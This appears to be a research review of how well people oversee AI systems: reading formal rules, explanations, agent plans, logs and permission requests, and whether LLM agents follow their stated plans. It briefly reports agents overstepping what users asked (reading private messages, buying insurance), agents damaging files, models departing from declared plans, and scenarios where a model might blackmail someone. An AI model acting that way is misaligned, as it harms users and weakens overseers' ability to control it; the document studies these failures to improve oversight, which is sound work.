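There are two ways to satisfy the formula. Either *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 (φ₁) and *v* stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or *z* reaches 1.69 at some point between 470 and 491 (not φ₁) and *y* drops below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Readers can easily misread "not φ₁" as "*z* is never below 1.69", but *z* only has to reach 1.69 once.

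Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret such formulas, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors. To test it, they recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 games of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red opponents, and it could take any path that its STL rules allowed. Participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They had to say whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or left no possible path, and they earned more for correct answers.

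On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33%. But half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have averaged 50%.

Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning path. A reviewer who does this will tend to approve unsafe rules.

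Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. People who knew formal methods did slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were also very confident, whether right or wrong, although they are too few to establish this firmly. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans. The rules in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph, which he called "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

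Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether practice would help. Their 55 participants each judged whether ten sets of rules were safe in a similar game, where the robot had 30 steps to reach a goal. A control group only gave their judgments. Two other groups first had to draw paths the rules allowed, either three winning paths to show the rules were safe or one losing path to show they weren't. For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

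The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up, which left about 15 in each group, so a real gain of ten points remains possible. These scores can't be compared with the earlier 45%, because this test had only two answers to choose from and guessing would score 50%.

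This time, people did not do significantly worse on unsafe rules. But in the group without feedback, those who wrongly approved unsafe rules were more likely to have drawn paths that the rules allowed. They understood the rules well enough to find ways of winning but missed the ways of losing. One participant instead looked for ways of losing by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

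The wording of the rules probably also made the task harder. Hurley and colleagues wrote them as grid coordinates because a rule such as "reach the goal and always stay more than two squares from an opponent" would have made the answer obvious. Engineers who write rules by hand can often use plain wording like this, but rules that software has learned from data may come only as thresholds, like the 1.69 in the formula above.

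### Seeing inside a price model

Transparency can make a model easier to predict and its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. In the first three experiments, some people had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw these fixed numbers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

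In the first experiment, people who could see inside the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Near the end, everyone saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see inside the model corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

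Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who saw only the price may also have benefited from misunderstanding the model. They seem to have assumed it would account for the layout, so they guessed a lower prediction than it gave, and that guess then influenced their own estimate.

The second experiment produced the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people who saw the numbers still corrected it less, so the low guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the numbers no longer made a significant difference. A warning like this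 is easy to add, but only if the software can detect unusual cases.

Transparency did help the researchers. They could see from the numbers that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the invented apartment to exploit this. An engineer who studies a model before deployment may therefore gain much more from seeing inside it than someone who checks one price after another.

### Reading too much into an explanation

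People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged one statement that the explanation confirmed or contradicted, and one that it gave too little information to judge. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right response to a claim that more insulin would raise it was "cannot infer".

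A chart of how the prediction changed with two measurements was the easiest to understand, and 85% of people were right about what it showed. For an importance chart, 68% were right. Only 53% understood a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to a person's data that would change the prediction. When the explanation was the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree, 50% were right.

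People did much worse on questions the explanations left open. With the counterfactual, 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, and fewer did with the other explanations. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the clearest explanations are especially easy to over-read, but this rests mostly on the contrast with the counterfactual, since people over-read the model itself about as often as the two charts. People who over-read the importance chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Someone who sees a "judge eligibility" step in a refund agent's diagram could similarly assume that the agent judges eligibility correctly, which the diagram doesn't show.

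### Predicting one decision

Explicit policies do better when people only have to predict a single decision. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's decisions from a decision tree, a text or a program, and were most accurate overall with the tree. But people with little computing experience did better with a modified version of the text than with the tree or the program. Participants tended to prefer text even though they predicted less accurately with it, much as participants did in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

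Predicting one decision takes much less work than checking a whole policy. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people had to work out which move a decision tree would choose in the video game MsPacman, which means following one branch. If every branch had ten yes-or-no questions, this would take ten steps. But such a tree would have 1,024 endings, and someone checking whether any are dangerous may have to examine them all.

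Some evidence that policies are readable is only opinion. For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts said which of four kinds of policy they found most interpretable. They were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully. Their answers show which kind looked most readable, but not whether the experts could have predicted a policy's behaviour or found a mistake in it.

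*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead of running user studies, which are expensive. It also cites an argument that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. But size is an imperfect guide to readability. The STL rules ranged from 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and from 43 to 97 in the second, and neither study found that longer rules led to significantly more errors. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which complex explanations slowed people down without necessarily making them less accurate. However, people were worst at predicting the price model's output when they could see all eight of its numbers. Real policies can be much larger than any of these, so the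 experiments may understate the effect of size.

### Judging examples instead of reading rules

Tools that help people check rules have had clearer benefits than extra practice. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for choosing among candidate versions of a formal rule, which a language model might have written. PICK finds examples that the candidates treat differently, and the person marks which ones the rule should allow. The tool eliminates a candidate once it conflicts with two of the person's answers.

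In one task, people had to choose a pattern that matches words made of *a*s and *b*s, with at least two letters and a *b* in every even position. Of the 50 people who just read the candidate patterns, 19 chose one that matches only words with an even number of letters. An example such as "aba" shows the mistake, since it meets the description but has three letters.

Prasad and colleagues tested four text patterns and three access policies, which specify who may view or change a document or system. Each group had 50 people, and the table shows the share who answered correctly.

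| Task | Read the candidates | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of *a*s and *b*s | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (every candidate was wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

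In five of the seven tasks, at least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the group that read the candidates. Experience did not make up for the lack of a tool, since none of the 13 candidate readers who regularly used such text patterns got both the *a*-and-*b* task and the dates right.

Prasad and colleagues also tried PICK with linear temporal logic, which is related to STL. Novices found the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. This comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit, because the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the novices always had a correct one among the candidates.

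A related tool by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) also asks people to accept or reject examples. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, its translations into logic were 1.57 times as accurate as those of the best existing methods, and it reduced manual checking by a factor of up to 10.8.

### What a program can check

Tools like PICK need rules with an exact meaning. A program can compute which words one pattern matches and another doesn't, but it can't reliably make the same kind of comparison between two paragraphs of ordinary English. So a structure that people misread can still be very useful for oversight.

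A program could answer the question that people got wrong in the STL experiments by searching for a path that obeys the rules and loses. If it finds one, it can show the reviewer that path. If no such path exists, and at least one path obeys the rules, the rules guarantee a win.

If the robot can stay put or move in four directions at each of 30 steps, it has about 10²¹ possible paths. The program can search combinations of square and step instead, and a ten-by-ten grid has only about 3,000 of these. If the rules include three things that must happen eventually, the program must also track which have happened, which raises the number to about 24,000. A computer can search that many almost instantly.

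Engineers already have tools for harder versions of this problem. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes a tool that checks properties written in that logic for systems with both continuous motion and discrete switches, and guarantees the result up to stated bounds. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers four robots whose state machines had 5 to 25 states. Software turned the requirements into formal statements for checking, and the results into evidence for a safety case. Each conversion took less than 0.6 seconds on a modest computer.

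With such tools, a reviewer can focus on the requirement, which is often much shorter than the policy. But people still have to choose the right requirement. Hurley and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because winning the game was easy to define. They point out that real requirements, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, are much harder to define.

A person can also teach software the wrong requirement. In *CEDAR* (2026), an expert corrected examples until the software learned rules for Minecraft, such as mining only at night. A mistaken correction could have produced the wrong rule, and a proof that the agent obeyed that rule would not have revealed the mistake.

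Examples can help people find such mistakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) defines STL formulas for dangerous driving situations. The team wrote them using a debugger that generates examples of what a formula allows. Even with backgrounds in logic, they found it useful for spotting differences between what they had written and what they meant.

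## How well people catch errors by LLM agents

People who supervise LLM agents mostly read plans, logs and summaries in ordinary English, which are far easier to follow than temporal logic. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether these help people notice an agent's errors. Many of the experiments are small, and in nearly all of them people missed a large share of the errors. People did much better when a test visibly failed, or when someone had already checked the agent's work for them.

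### Editing a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant that writes a step-by-step plan and then carries it out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. Each of the 248 participants worked through six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant's plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three.

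One group could edit each plan and then approve or change each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Two groups could do only one of these things, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | No involvement | Controlled actions only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
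| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, people's involvement made no significant difference. It helped in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always failed unless someone split the step in two, and few people did. In the trip task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who controlled its actions sometimes corrected this. But people's edits also lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

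Involvement also failed to bring people's trust into line with the quality of the assistant's work. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about half the time, because people trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each flawed plan. The researchers suspect that the plans' neat, logical structure misled people. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

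This measure is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time with no human involvement, so people had some reason to trust it. Trust in the final results is a better test, and involvement made no significant difference there either. For the trip to Japan, only 28% to 42% of each group judged the result correctly. People who took part in a stage were less confident about it and found the work more demanding, but they were no better at telling good results from bad ones.

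### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

Participants first used the existing display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. They could check and correct its work, but many of the completed results were still wrong: 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.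 One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand, all with links to annotated screenshots. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were right.

| Display | What it showed | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
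|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A short written justification | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The flowchart did worst at exposing errors. Half of the participants said at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence, such as finding the price page, reading the price and multiplying it by four, even if the agent read the wrong price.

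However, each display had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgements each, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. People spent the most time with the specification and went back to the agent's full log most often when using it, so extra effort may explain some of its advantage.

The final study combined the most useful parts into one interface. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant lines and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

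Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual values. It also includes a small correction because small samples exaggerate such differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly identified an error took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and the correction factor 0.97, so

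g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65

Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (effect size 0.18), and it rose because people rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (effect size 0.85). The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers ticked any requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, whether or not it was.

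With only twelve participants, the study can't settle much. The 95% interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may have made people much faster or not faster at all. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy may have fallen moderately or risen a lot. The interval for confidence after a missed error starts at 0.01, so it only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, since they were calculated as if several answers from the same person were independent. A study like this would need roughly 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy effect of 0.18, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores with the two interfaces.

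### Code that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In the last two, it failed the tests, and a message pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

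Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. The time they spent was a much better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

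Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise it, and in another four they recognised it but failed to fix it.

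One function had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this defect, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The requirements were explicit, and participants could open the full list at any time, but many didn't turn a requirement into a test that the code could fail.

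Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw their results for the first three tasks and 51% afterwards, although their confidence barely changed. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

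The overall detection rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

### When explanations helped

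*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms, and half of the plans from the language model were wrong. People judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a statistically significant gain.

However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and said in each one whether the plan was right. In a typical explanation, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. People in the explanation condition read the explanation before accepting or rejecting the plan, while those in the comparison condition decided without one. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from being told the result of a correct check, though some still gave the wrong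 answer. It doesn't show that they would benefit from the agent's own account of its plan, which might contain the same mistake as the plan.

This is still useful to know, because the robot's world has exact rules that a program could use to find the missing step and report it in much the same words.

Chen and colleagues also let people have the model rewrite the plan from a point they chose. With this feature, people's judgements were no more accurate (1.38 out of 2) and their trust tended to rise, but neither change was statistically significant. He and colleagues also found that taking part in the planning did not make people better judges of the plan.

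### What people approve in practice

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied and usually have only a few things to check, whereas users of coding agents may face hundreds of permission requests in a single session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users could have read every request and still approved that many. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

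Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in place of human approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused fewer commands later on.

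Smaller surveys suggest that many people don't closely read what agents show them. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely would make a user "more of a maintainer of AI".

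Even a user who reads an agent's request for approval carefully may miss an error if the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

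People may also relax over months of working with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code, and the study had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

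### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of approving actions one by one could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

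One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the user. A third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. Only the difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

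The main reason was that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The group that decided on every action approved 40%. Part of this gap may arise because people who strongly objected to a type of action chose "never" and so weren't asked about it. But that can't explain why the rule-writers blocked less overall. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the risky actions.

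The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions that they covered. Explicit rules helped here because software enforced them, however tired or inattentive the user was, but people chose "never" only 16 times.

Yan's results are limited because assignment was not fully random. Late in recruitment, all new participants went into the rule-writing group. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome, since all 31 rule-writers who were asked to let the assistant call the airport and confirm a flight said yes.

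Better-designed permission requests might get people to limit what an agent can do more often. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface offered structured options. Narrower permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but this finding doesn't show that users became better at spotting a bad request.

### Overviews, requirements and evidence

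An overview of an agent's process seems the least useful kind of explicitness for catching errors. The errors in these experiments were often in details, such as an estimated ticket price or an ignored refund, and an overview leaves out most details. People may also stop checking if the overall process looks sensible.

Overviews can still help people decide whether an agent is about to do what they want. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have wanted a different approach rather than found a mistake, but the figure suggests they at least read the plans. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies also found it hard to understand a checklist without knowing how the agent had reached its answer.

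Lists of requirements and assumptions look more promising, although the evidence for them is thin. A list of assumptions can alert people to choices they didn't know the agent had made. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. A tick beside a requirement is only as reliable as the check behind it. The ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface repeated what the agent had recorded, and people caught no more errors with them. Chen and colleagues' explanations came from people who knew whether the plan was right, and participants' judgements improved with them.

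Links to evidence probably saved people time, but they still had to know what to look for. Evidence is most useful when it would look different if the agent had made a mistake. For example, the balance after an equal charge and refund should match the starting balance. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in only about half of the silent-defect cases, so a display could suggest a test that would expose it or run the test for them.

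Changing which actions a person encounters may matter as much as changing how those actions are presented. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

A diagram of the refund agent's four states would therefore be a poor basis for checking individual refunds. Managers would probably catch more mistakes if the display showed the requirement that is in doubt, such as "the item arrived damaged", next to the customer's photograph, and showed whether anything other than the model had checked that requirement.

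## Whether LLM agents follow the plans they state

A plan helps people predict an agent or catch its mistakes only if the agent follows it. In some systems, ordinary code runs the plan step by step, which leaves the agent little room to depart from it. More often the plan is text in the agent's history, and the model can depart from it at any point. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often do, although the size of the gap between plan and actions depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

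### Two ways to measure fidelity

The simpler method compares the plan with the agent's log, the list of actions that its software records. Suppose a coding agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. If the log shows those actions in that order, the run matches the plan.

If an agent's actions match its stated plan, that doesn't prove the plan caused them. Many coding agents would read, edit and test code without a plan, because they learned to work that way in training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that without a plan it fell back on workflows learned in training. The plan and the actions may therefore match because both come from the same learned workflow. Similarly, a driving model's written reasoning can match its path because both are based on the same images. The plan would still help someone predict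 what the agent will do, but changing the plan might not change the agent's actions.

A correct answer doesn't show that an agent's reasoning was sound, either. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly answered "Animorphs" to a question about a book series. Its reasoning was circular because it started from an unchecked guess that already assumed the answer.

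The other method is to change the plan and see whether the actions change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point and compares the new answer with the original. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested agents with eight variations of a plan. Agents fixed more software issues with the standard plan than without one, and a poor plan hurt their performance more than having none. Agents that ignored their plans would have shown neither effect. But these agents were given their plans as instructions, and they may treat plans they write themselves differently.

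Experiments that edit a plan can also understate its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Hand-written changes to the model's reasoning had little effect on how often it did either. Replacement text generated by the model itself had much larger effects, and some changes eliminated the behaviour entirely. A model may treat a sentence it would never have written as a mistake and correct for it. The same problem may have affected the experiments that edited the reasoning of driving models.

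When a plan and a run disagree, the agent may have been unable to do what it planned. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites and found that the main bottleneck was carrying out individual steps, such as finding the right button. The plans were also longer than necessary. Those written in plain English averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plans, so skipping one of those steps could be an improvement.

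### How often agents keep to a declared plan

The most direct comparison of plans and actions comes from Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. They asked three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) to choose a planning mode for each task and then write a plan. There were four modes:

- Predefined: the agent writes the whole plan in advance and doesn't revise it.
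- Sequential: the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest.
- Hierarchical: the agent divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- Search: the agent writes up to four plans and tries each from the start, and a model picks the best attempt.

In one condition, the plan was only text. The model read it along with everything else in its history and chose one action at a time. A rule-based verifier then matched the planned steps to the logged actions. A run passed if every checkable step appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. In another condition, separate code for each mode controlled the run, so the agent had to use the mode it had declared.

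The table shows the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the plan, as text | Success with the plan as text | Success with code for the declared mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 22–27% | 15–54% | 56–72% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 12–25% | 13–36% | 26–42% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 4% | 3–11% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% | 30–47% | 40–46% |

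On three of the four benchmarks, most runs did not follow the declared plan. The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for runs that did follow it on those three, but this omits the lowest result, Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

The test is strict because one unmatched step fails the whole run. If each step had an independent 80% chance of matching, about 37% of plans with four or five steps would pass, and about 23% of those with six or seven. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld were close to this, at 37% and 21%, so it may have followed most of its steps even though it followed few of its plans in full. The other two models did worse on longer plans than this calculation would suggest, with one falling from 37% to 10% and the other from 50% to 5%.

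People also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The verifier agreed with each annotator about as well (κ = 0.31 and 0.34). In one run, the agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa one at a time, but it first tried to pick up both before carrying them separately. A strict judge might call that a departure from the plan, but the verifier's rules allow extra actions.

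Using code that matched the declared mode raised success in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since search mode tries several plans. But on ALFWorld, search still beat an agent without a plan by 12 to 38 percentage points when that agent also got three attempts and the same judge. Oota and colleagues highlight a larger gain for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, but that figure compares the plan as text with using search on every task, whatever mode the model had declared. When the code followed DeepSeek's own choice of mode, success was 72%. The models' choices of mode worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

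For someone who reviews plans before a run, it may matter more that a language model's ratings of the ALFWorld plans, on a scale from 0 to 3, had almost no relation to success (a correlation of at most 0.18). DeepSeek's text-only plans had an average rating of 2.84 and those runs succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and those runs succeeded 91% of the time.

### When the measurement is wrong

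Sometimes an agent seems not to follow its plan because what it stated has been misread. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had each language model play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker and examined whether it acted on its conclusions, for example whether it raised after concluding that it should.

One method searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. The action did not match this conclusion in 26.4% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But agents often mention several options before they settle on one, and the search frequently picked the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Gemini's.

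The other method required the agent to state its decision on a line in a fixed format, and the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. For Gemini, roughly nine in ten of the apparent mismatches were therefore errors by the phrase search. Monitoring an agent by searching its prose could raise false alarms at a similar rate, and a fixed field for the decision is a simple way to avoid them. However, the agent wrote this line just before it acted, so the line's accuracy is little evidence that an agent will follow a plan it wrote twenty steps earlier.

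Most of the remaining gap lay between the reasoning and the conclusion. To examine it, Wang had agents write out two estimates, a rule and a decision. The estimates were equity (the player's chance of winning) and pot odds (the share of the resulting pot that the player must pay to stay in). For example, paying 20 chips into a pot of 100 gives pot odds of 20/120, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

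In one case, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, which required a raise, but decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". It then called, so comparing only the decision with the action would not have revealed the departure from the rule.

Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these departures. Bad estimates accounted for 38% of those classified, misapplying the rule for 33%, and close calls for 29%. Misapplied rules alone affected 11% of all decisions, so someone who predicted Haiku's action from its own numbers and rule would have been wrong at least that often. The figure for DeepSeek-Reasoner was only 3%, so the problem varies a lot between models.

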